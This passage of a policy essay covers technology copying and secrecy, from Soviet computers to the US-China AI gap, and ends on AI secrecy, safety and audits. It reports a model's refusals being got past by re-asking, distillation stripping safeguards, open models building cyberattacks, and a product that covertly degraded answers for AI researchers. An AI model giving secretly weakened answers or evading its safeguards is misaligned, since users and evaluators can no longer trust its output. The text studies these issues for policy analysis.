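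The Soviet Union mainly wanted to use IBM's enormous stock of programs. IBM published manuals that described exactly what each instruction did, because its customers needed them, and Soviet agencies obtained copies of the software. The engineers then had to make Soviet circuits behave the same way. The first of the new computers came out in 1972, about seven years after IBM's first deliveries. They could run IBM's programs, but they were less reliable and had poor disk drives. IBM had announced a successor, the System/370, in 1970.

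Soviet spies also collected chips, designs and manufacturing equipment on a huge scale. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer, gave French intelligence thousands of pages about this, including lists of what Soviet officials wanted. Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American engineers from Julius Rosenberg's spy ring, brought their knowledge with them when they moved to the Soviet bloc, and later ran an electronics design bureau in Leningrad. By the end of the 1970s Soviet factories were making a copy of Intel's 8080 processor, which had gone on sale in 1974. The American company Digital Equipment was so sure its chips would be copied that it etched a joke in Russian on one of them for the engineers who would cut it open.

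The United States and its allies tried to slow all this with CoCom, a committee they set up in 1949 to agree on what they would not sell to communist countries. CoCom had no treaty and left enforcement to its members. Its lists covered advanced computers and, more importantly, the machines for making chips.

The Soviet effort to make quieter submarine propellers shows why such controls mattered and how they failed. The John Walker spy ring gave Moscow information about how to make the very quiet propellers used on American submarines. The information was of little use at first because, as Gilli and Gilli explain, Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway evaded CoCom's rules and sold the Soviet Union the machines and controls it needed.

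Chips were harder, because the factories needed hundreds of such machines, very pure chemicals and people who could keep the yield up. The target also kept moving. Suppose the number of transistors on a leading chip doubles every two years. If a copier is always t years behind, its best chip has this fraction of the leader's transistors:

2<sup>−t/2</sup>

After seven years that is about 9%. Anyone who takes seven years to copy each generation never closes the gap, even if every copy is exact. Copying IBM also meant Soviet designers had to wait for its next machine before they knew what to build, and many of their own projects ended.

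It isn't clear how much of the gap CoCom caused. Soviet factories had production quotas and no competitors, and they sold few computers to ordinary customers, whose complaints and money helped American companies improve. Those problems would have existed without CoCom. But CoCom also kept the Soviet Union from legally buying the best chipmaking equipment, so Soviet engineers had to solve more technical problems on their own.

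### Secrets that held

Secrecy also had some successes. No German or Japanese spy got into the Manhattan Project. It is harder to judge how much this held Germany back, because the Germans had discovered fission themselves and had good physicists. Holloway gives several possible reasons why they made so little progress, including a divided scientific community and Werner Heisenberg's failure to work out how much material a bomb needed. Secrecy may have denied them the facts that would have made them try harder.

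A country can also keep a secret and still lose its lead, because others may discover the same thing independently. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without agreeing on a secret key beforehand. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, but American academics published the same idea in 1976 and a practical system the next year, so Britain's lead lasted only a few years.

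Historians may never learn of other secrets that held, so a list of famous thefts can overstate how often secrets leak. Suppose ten of twenty secrets leak. If historians hear of all ten leaks but only two of the secrets that held, they will think that 10 out of 12, or 83%, leaked, when the true share is half.

Leaks can also stay hidden. In 2019, about 70 years after the event, two historians identified Oscar Seborer as a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). OSTI lists several sources inside the project whom nobody has named. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet intelligence never found out who he was. The share of secrets that leaked could therefore be higher or lower than the known cases suggest. The length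 of a lead is easier to measure, because people usually notice when a rival's bomb or aircraft appears.

### How long the leads lasted

Each lead in the table is measured from the first working use to the copier's first comparable use. The centrifuge dates are rough. The J-20 was still behind the F-22 two years after entering service.

| Technology | How it got out | Lead | What the copier still lacked |
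|---|---|---|---|
| British cotton spinning, copied in the US | An emigrant's memory | 1771–1790, 19 years | Toolmakers and trained workers |
| *Dreadnought*, copied by Germany | Purchases and observation | 1906 to 1909–11, 3–5 years | Very little |
| American atomic bomb, copied by the Soviet Union | Spies | 1945–1949, 4 years | A stockpile |
| B-29, copied by the Soviet Union | Captured aircraft | 1944–1949, 5 years | Range and jet engines |
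| IBM System/360, copied by the Soviet bloc | Manuals, software and samples | 1965–1972, 7 years | Reliable parts and good disk drives |
| Urenco's centrifuges, copied by Pakistan | An insider | Early 1970s to early 1980s, about 10 years | Later, more powerful models |
| F-22, followed by China's J-20 | Hacking, wreckage and foreign experts | 2005–2017, at least 12 years | Engines, stealth and software, as of 2019 |

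The amount stolen doesn't explain why some countries caught up faster than others. Germany was the fastest with hardly any theft, while China took much longer despite having terabytes of stolen data.

Complexity partly explains how long each lead lasted, especially for the stealth fighter, but the longest lead in the table was for a fairly simple spinning machine. The United States in 1790 had almost no factories to build one in, whereas Germany in 1906 had Krupp and large shipyards, and the Soviet Union had excellent physicists and factories that already made American-type engines. The copier's own industry therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the complexity of what it copied. So did money and political priority, since Stalin could order hundreds of factories to drop other work.

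Dependence on foreign suppliers slowed copiers when they couldn't replace those suppliers at home. Tupolev could get nearly every part of his bomber from Soviet factories, but the submarine builders had to wait for Japanese machine tools, and China's EUV team is still waiting for good enough mirrors.

How useful an outdated copy was depended on the copier's purpose. A bomb built to the 1945 design was still devastating in 1949, and an old centrifuge can still enrich uranium. But a computer built to the 1965 design was obsolete by 1972, so the Soviet Union had to start copying again.

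## How long does a lead in AI last, and how much of it rests on secrets?

Britain led the United States in cotton spinning for 19 years, and the Soviet bloc took seven years to copy IBM's computers. In AI, the best closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese, and most estimates put the gap between them at three to eight months. The estimates differ mainly because evaluators use different tests.

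### Counting back from an open model

To measure the gap between open and closed models, an evaluator takes the best open model's score and finds when a closed model first did as well. The research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines the results of many tests. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so Kimi was at least five months behind.

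That figure is imprecise, because Kimi's true score could be anywhere from 148 to 159 within Epoch's margin of error. If it were just under 150, Kimi would only have caught up with OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and the gap would be more than eight months. Epoch's main estimate averages over the leading open models since January, so an error in any one score matters less.

Many of China's best models are open-weight, so the same estimates apply to both the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag. In Epoch's spring data, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly lower than the open-weight Kimi K2.6.

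Governments test models too. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model scoring 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the Beijing company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers the same model's hacking skills.

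| Published | Evaluator | What it tested | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index | Average of leading models | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Nine tests in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index | Average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
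| July 2026 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |

AISI had measured open models as 6 to 10 months behind in hacking through most of 2025, so they were catching up in that area while Epoch's estimate of the overall gap rose by a month.

Private companies publish similar comparisons. Dborin, in *Prediction*, discusses a graph that applies the same method to the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and forecasts that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. That date has passed, and open models are still some months behind.

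### Kimi K3 and the choice of test

How long a lead appears to last depends heavily on the test. Moonshot released its next big model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026, and it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead.

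A week later, government testers reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best American models each used about 20 of the flaws to run code of their choice on the target, while Kimi K3 did so with none. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests.

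Easy tests don't show the gap between GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, because both models can solve nearly every problem. CAISI scored them at 98.6% and 99.5% on one set of high-school competition problems, but they scored 21% and 57% on building attacks from the Chrome flaws.

Public tests can also hide a lead, because developers may train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test with private tasks. This is a good reason to trust the longer estimates more, at least for general ability.

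### Has the six-month gap in hacking gone?

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. They relied largely on Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that the model could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it five months earlier.

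Other testers were less impressed. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In October, researchers put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leaders on a combined index of hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release, Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview.

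So the committees' claim holds for some tasks, including the short ones on which AISI had already measured a four-month gap in July, but the broadest recent measure still gives at least six months. The difference matters less to an attacker, because CAISI tested the closed models with some of their safeguards off, but paying customers get them with those safeguards on. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and remove its safeguards.

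Even a lead of a few months can be useful. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything similar.

### Models that outsiders can't test

All these estimates measure the lead from when a closed model becomes known. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January, uses it internally for three months and releases it in April. If a Chinese lab releases an equally good model in August, the public gap is four months, but the American lab had the ability seven months before that release. If the Chinese lab had also held its model back for a month, the gap between the dates they finished would be six months.

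Mythos Preview gives some idea of how much holding back a model can affect the published gap. On the Chrome test, the best model on general sale in CAISI's July comparison scored 41%, about 19 points above GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, was 36 points above it. If a company doesn't announce its best model, outsiders can't make this comparison. The true gap is therefore probably larger than the published one, unless Chinese laboratories hold their models back for just as long.

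### Computing power or secret methods?

A laboratory could be ahead because it has better methods or because it has more chips. The best attempt to separate the two is the study of 809 models by Mertens and colleagues, who fitted this equation to scores on a test called MMLU-Pro:

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>c</sub> log<sub>10</sub> c + δ<sub>t</sub> + ν<sub>j</sub> + ε

Here y is a model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, and the left side is its log-odds. The constant β<sub>0</sub> sets the starting level, c is the computing power used in training, and β<sub>c</sub> is the effect of using ten times more of it. The term δ<sub>t</sub> covers progress that all developers share in period t, and ν<sub>j</sub> covers whatever developer j does better or worse than others throughout the study, which the team calls its "secret sauce". The last term, ε, covers everything else, such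 as an unusually good or bad training run.

The team estimated β<sub>c</sub> at 0.79. A model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the computing power, because its log-odds would rise from zero to 0.79.

The other terms can be turned into computing power too. Shared progress between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, was worth 0.69:

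10<sup>0.69 ÷ 0.79</sup> ≈ 7.5

Developers in the last period could therefore get the same score with about 7.5 times less computing power. The two periods are about 20 months apart, so a secret that halves the computing power a developer needs would save as much as roughly seven months of shared progress. One good trick could in principle account for the whole gap between American and Chinese models, but this is only a rough guide because progress was uneven.

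Computing power mattered most for the best models. It accounted for 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The paper summarises these shares as 80–90%. GPT-4.5 scored 2.5 log-odds points higher than Llama 2 70B. Extra computing power would have added 2.9 points, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's own methods 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was rather inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which took away 1.3.

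The study's other well-known figure is that developers explain 14–18% of the differences in performance among all the models, though this rose to 34% in some smaller samples. Computing power explained 32% of the differences across all 809 models. Nearly half of the differences were not explained by the developer, the date or the computing power, so even a company with good methods can't count on every training run going well.

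Methods made a much bigger difference to small models. The computing power needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers during the study, and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. Half of the 50-fold gain came from shared progress and half from developers' own methods. That comparison ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and distilling from it. The total leaves out the computing power that went into the larger model, so some of the gain came from computing that wasn't counted.

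### How far to trust the 80–90%

The largest weakness is that closed developers don't publish how much computing power they use for training. The team calculated it as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, and for the big closed models it took both numbers from a website's estimates. This put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, eight times what Epoch AI estimates for xAI's later Grok 4. If the figure for GPT-4.5 is much too high, so is the share of progress that the team credits to computing power.

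Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those estimates and still found computing power to be the main cause. But the best remaining model was then DeepSeek V3, for which they used a figure of about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Epoch's figure for later models built on V3 is about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, some 15 times lower, probably because V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token and the formula counted them all. With Epoch's figure and the team's own 0.79, computing power would explain about 30% of the improvement from Llama 2 to V3 instead of about 80%. The printed total in this check also doesn't match its parts, so the check offers little reassurance.

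The estimates for individual developers are uncertain too. OpenAI appears to use computing power about ten times as efficiently as small developers, but the margin of error runs from one-fifth to several hundred times. The study therefore can't show whether OpenAI has better methods than a small developer. Microsoft's advantage of about 60 times is much clearer, but its models were mostly small.

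The results also come mostly from one test, MMLU-Pro. On a mathematics test, computing power still explained about three-quarters of the best models' performance, but shared progress was equivalent to having 11 times as much computing power, compared with 7.5 times on MMLU-Pro. The most efficient tenth of major developers' models were at least 186 times as efficient as the least efficient tenth, compared with 41 times on MMLU-Pro. Methods may well matter more for skills that developers can train directly.

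That is a serious problem for anyone applying the study to 2026. The data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models such as o1, so they miss most of the recent work on reinforcement learning. The study also gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole period, as if its methods never changed. According to Baptista and Chen, Zhipu said it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 but gave it more post-training, in longer and more varied task environments. The study's formula would hardly reflect this extra training, although the training produced the strongest open model for hacking.

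Part of a developer effect is engineering skill, which a rival can't get by stealing a file, so the effect is not a measure of secrecy. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives skill as the simplest explanation for how Zhipu keeps up with the leaders, since Zhipu has worked on this line of models longer than almost anyone. Distillation may also have helped, though nobody has shown how much.

Computing power is still probably the largest cause of the American lead, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 80–90%. The chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which use machines made by the Dutch company ASML, and China can't easily copy the factories or the machines. If computing power is the main cause, an American laboratory may owe more of its lead to these two companies' secrets than to its own.

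### Rebuilding a program from the finished product

A secret also lasts only as long as it takes someone to reverse engineer the product, and AI has sharply cut that time for software. By 2026, hobbyists were using AI to recover the source code of commercial video games, which had previously taken teams of volunteers years.

Programmers write a game in source code, which people can read. A compiler translates this into machine code, the instructions that a processor runs, and buyers normally get only the machine code. To work backwards, a hobbyist picks one small piece of the game, guesses its source code, and compiles the guess. The piece is finished when the result matches the original byte for byte. Until then, the hobbyist can see where the two differ and try again.

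TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that this automatic check is what makes the work suit AI agents. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of getting a piece right on each attempt. After 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is:

1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 99.4%

The comparison then identifies the right answer with almost no effort. Without it, the agent would have about five good answers mixed in with 95 bad ones, and someone would have to read them all.

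Even a perfect match usually lacks the programmers' comments and the names they gave things, because the compiler has thrown them away, so a person or an AI still has to work out what each piece is for. Many copiers don't need an exact match, only a program that behaves the same way. People have used AI to make mostly working imitations of Adobe and Microsoft Office programs, though it is unclear whether the imitations are legal.

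The private programming test on which GLM-5.2 did badly measures something close to this. CAISI gives a model a working tool in one programming language and asks for the same tool in another, then runs hidden tests on the result. Mythos Preview passed 80% of them, GPT-5.5 78% and GLM-5.2 42%. The task is easier than rebuilding a game because the model can read the original source code, but the results show that leading models can reproduce most of a program's behaviour without seeing the tests.

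Security fixes are vulnerable in the same way. When programmers publish a fix, an attacker can work backwards from it to find the flaw, then test automatically whether an attack works. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 did this for six releases of the Firefox browser before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each. In tests by Britain's AISI, safeguards did little to prevent such work. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused reverse-engineering tasks, but AISI got round this by asking again.

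### Why factories and training runs are different

An agent that can compile a guess and compare the result with the original once a minute can test 1,440 guesses a day. Someone trying to recover TSMC's process recipe has to run wafers through a factory, which takes about three months for an advanced chip. Engineers can test single steps faster and try several settings at once, but every attempt uses expensive machines. If the finished chip fails, they may not know which of a thousand steps caused the failure. A working chip doesn't prove that they found TSMC's settings, since different settings can give the same result.

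AI will surely help with parts of this work, such as simulating a step, reading microscope images or suggesting the next experiment. But it can't make a furnace run faster, and it can't check its guess against the original recipe, because chip buyers never get it.

Training recipes are somewhere in between. A full run takes months and costs too much for anyone to try thousands of recipes. But researchers can test many ideas on small models in hours, and AI agents can run those experiments. These small tests can mislead, though, because some methods only work in large models. A rival also doesn't need the original recipe, only one that works about as well, which is how DeepSeek could follow o1 within months.

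A company that hands over a program should now assume that a determined buyer can work out any method in it. Nvidia, for instance, distributes only the machine code for some of the software that makes its chips fast. Copyright and licence terms may stop a rival from selling the recovered code, but they do much less to stop it from learning the method, especially abroad. A method that AI can easily recover may also stop counting as a trade secret. Keeping the program on the company's own computers is safer, because the buyer can then study only the program's output.

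Manufacturing secrets should last much longer than software secrets. Even as software becomes easier to copy from the product, a rival will still need stolen recipes, experienced engineers or years of production to copy a factory. Chipmakers therefore have more reason to guard their files and keep their staff.

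## What does secrecy cost in safety and accountability?

AI companies say that secrecy protects the public as well as their profits, and OpenAI gave both reasons for withholding the details of GPT-4. The safety argument assumes that some capabilities are dangerous, that a rival's copy may lack the original's safeguards, and that a lead gives a company time to be careful.

### How a lead could make AI safer

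The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the original analysis of this trade-off in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He worried that the race to build very advanced AI would be closer if every developer had the same algorithms. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but a less careful rival would overtake a developer that did it with only a month's lead. A safety measure that makes the system slower or less capable causes the same problem.

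Having more competitors makes this worse. If each independently has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two competitors and about 65% with ten.

Few companies have a large enough lead for this argument to apply. The best Chinese open models are only months behind the leading American models, and secrecy accounts for only part of that gap. The leading American models are usually even closer to one another.

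There is reasonable evidence that some capabilities are dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes an exercise in which six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an AI expert and given 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one. Six teams is a tiny sample, but a model that can replace scarce expertise in designing a defence could presumably help with an attack too. This is a good reason to restrict who can use the model but a weaker reason to hide how Anthropic trained it, though a rival that knew the training method might eventually build something equally dangerous.

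### Do copies lose their safeguards?

Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would have the model without some of its safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 runs with extra classifiers that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and dangerous biology. Anthropic admits that a determined and highly capable state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unrestricted biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

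Distillation doesn't reliably pass on a teacher model's safety either, even when that is the aim. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 prompts in ten languages, designed to provoke harmful answers, and trained three small open models on its replies. On 3,150 other harmful prompts, the share that got an unsafe answer rose after training from 5.0% to 21.6% for Google's Gemma, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Alibaba's Qwen, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Meta's Llama, though the Llama increase could be chance. The rate for o1-mini itself was 3.1%.

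About a third of o1-mini's replies discussed sensitive subjects carefully instead of simply refusing, and the team suspects that these replies weakened the student models' guardrails. Removing them reduced or even reversed the damage, though the students remained worse at mathematics than before.

Commercial distillers mostly collect outputs from ordinary tasks, such as coding, but training on these can also erode safeguards. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that students distilled on harmless tasks became more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *DART* (2026), a student learned its teacher's reasoning without the constraints that kept the teacher's answers safe. After further training to repair this, the student was more accurate and less toxic than the original model.

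These experiments used small models, and other research has found that ordinary retraining on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, so copying isn't the only cause. The experiments still support a modest version of the premise, which is that a company that copies a model has to rebuild much of its safety and may not bother.

### Do leaders use their lead to be careful?

AI companies sometimes delay a model's general release for safety. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and refining it before release. Anthropic chose to let trusted defenders use Mythos Preview first.

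The release of Fable 5 is a more mixed case. Anthropic had considered models of this class too dangerous for general release, and it added new safeguards before selling one to the public. But it wanted to launch quickly and accepted that its classifiers would block some honest requests until it could improve them. The launch came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

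Under its safety framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This supports Bostrom's view that close competition makes caution harder. But a company with a longer lead might not use the extra time to be more careful, since it could build an even more powerful model instead. Outsiders usually can't tell which it chose, because the secrecy that protects its lead also hides the decision.

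### Mistakes that nobody outside can see

Bostrom also gave a good argument that secrecy makes it easier for developers to fool themselves about safety. They get plenty of feedback about whether a model is capable, because a weak one fails tests and loses customers, but much less about whether it is safe. Outside experts have less money at stake and can correct this bias.

Outsiders currently work mostly from public information and products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that published results seldom give exact test conditions or reveal whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. For example, a company might report that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests, but not that it tested only short requests in English.

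Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that officials shouldn't accept trade secrecy claims at face value, because companies may use them to hide choices that benefit themselves at the public's expense. They propose that companies first disclose information that reveals little to competitors, such as error rates. If a hiring program wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 30% of qualified women, the company would have to explain the difference or disclose more. This approach suits decisions about loans and jobs, where someone can count the errors. It would be harder to apply to a rare catastrophe, because no one can measure an error rate before one happens.

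Secrecy also makes companies repeat one another's work. Suppose five laboratories each spend $2 million finding out that the same training method teaches models to deceive their graders. If the first had published the result, the others could have saved a total of $8 million. The greater danger is that a laboratory misses the problem and releases the model.

Companies could publish much of this without giving away a training recipe. Bostrom thought that sharing safety techniques was clearly good as long as it didn't reveal too much else, and that openness about a company's goals and governance was generally welcome. He was less sure about openness about capabilities, which helps society prepare but may speed up the race to build advanced AI. He worried most about openness about code and algorithms in the final stages of that race. He noted that a company could publish its code and algorithms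 now and stop later, but then nobody could rely on its promise to share the benefits.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in the 319-page system card that the model would secretly give worse answers to people trying to build leading AI models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, published the original wording. The restriction applied to requests about subjects such as large-scale training systems and AI chip design. To weaken an answer, Anthropic might alter the user's request, adjust the model's internal calculations or use slightly retrained weights.

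Anthropic expected this to affect about three in every 10,000 requests. The company already openly blocked suspected distillation and dangerous requests about biology and hacking. The hidden limits applied to people who wanted Claude's help with their own research, whether or not they were copying Claude.

The company gave the safety argument for secrecy as its reason. It feared speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was uncertain how severe the risk was. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build a competing model, and it thought a technical barrier would stop people who ignored those terms.

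Researchers and developers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else. His objection is strong, because restricting rivals doesn't slow the leader and may widen its advantage.

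The secrecy could also have corrupted research. Someone testing whether Fable 5 could design a training system might have measured the weakened version and published a score that was too low. If that score was part of a safety assessment, readers would have underestimated how much the model could speed up AI development. With an open refusal, the tester would at least have known that the result was incomplete.

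Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the safeguard visible. In a statement that Willison quotes, it explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes longer. A hidden one can be narrower and block fewer honest requests, which had let Anthropic release the model sooner. Flagged requests now go openly to the less capable Opus 4.8. Those made through the API instead fail with a stated reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback.

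Anthropic kept the restriction itself. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defends the company's right to stop others from using its model to build rivals, and calls only the concealment a serious mistake. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal altogether. The critics could object only because Anthropic had described the safeguard in its own document, and they might never have noticed it otherwise.

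### What companies may black out

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) recommended that the state adopt a policy of "trust but verify", with more disclosure, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. Three months later, California passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model.

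A company may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. No official has to approve the redactions first. A company could therefore hide an embarrassing result by labeling it a trade secret, although the law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

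SB 53 also requires some confidential disclosure. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public can't request these summaries, but they give the office some information about models that no customer has seen.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 let companies remove trade secrets from the safety plans they published, but gave state officials the right to see a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Amendments in 2026 brought the Act much closer to California's law, including its exception for trade secrets.

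### Employees who report a danger

Employees who know the redacted information have usually signed confidentiality agreements. Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. But a company can take serious risks with AI without breaking any law, and an employee who reports those risks may not be protected.

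SB 53 partly fills the gap. It bars developers from punishing or silencing staff who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. Staff may report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

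SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds data pipelines and discovers a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct. Neither SB 53 nor the federal trade secrets law protects someone who gives the details to a newspaper. The RAISE Act leaves whistleblower protection to New York's general labour law, which is broader than SB 53 in one respect, since it also protects former employees and many contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

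### Auditors with confidential access

One compromise is to let independent auditors see the secrets but publish only their conclusions. Financial auditors already do this with company accounts. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to examine training processes, model internals, the use of computing power and records of safety decisions, and to interview staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted version.

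They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors study particular models and depend heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors would see more private information and examine the whole company, because testing a model can't reveal whether managers ignored a warning or whether the company is already using a more dangerous model internally. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

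Current arrangements fall well short of this. Developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator and seldom publish the terms. They can influence when the tests happen, what the evaluator examines and whether the results are published. Evaluators who want to be invited back also have a reason to be lenient, especially if the company is paying them. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

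Confidential audits also create a security risk, since every auditor is another person who could leak a secret. A company can reduce this risk by showing auditors less, but that makes their conclusions less reliable. And the public has to trust an auditor whose evidence it can't see.

Illinois will test the idea on a larger scale. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a state law signed in July 2026 will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Yearly audits may be too infrequent, because a developer can change a model or its safeguards in a day. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's hidden safeguard within a week of the model's release, so an audit finished on launch day would have been out of date a week later.
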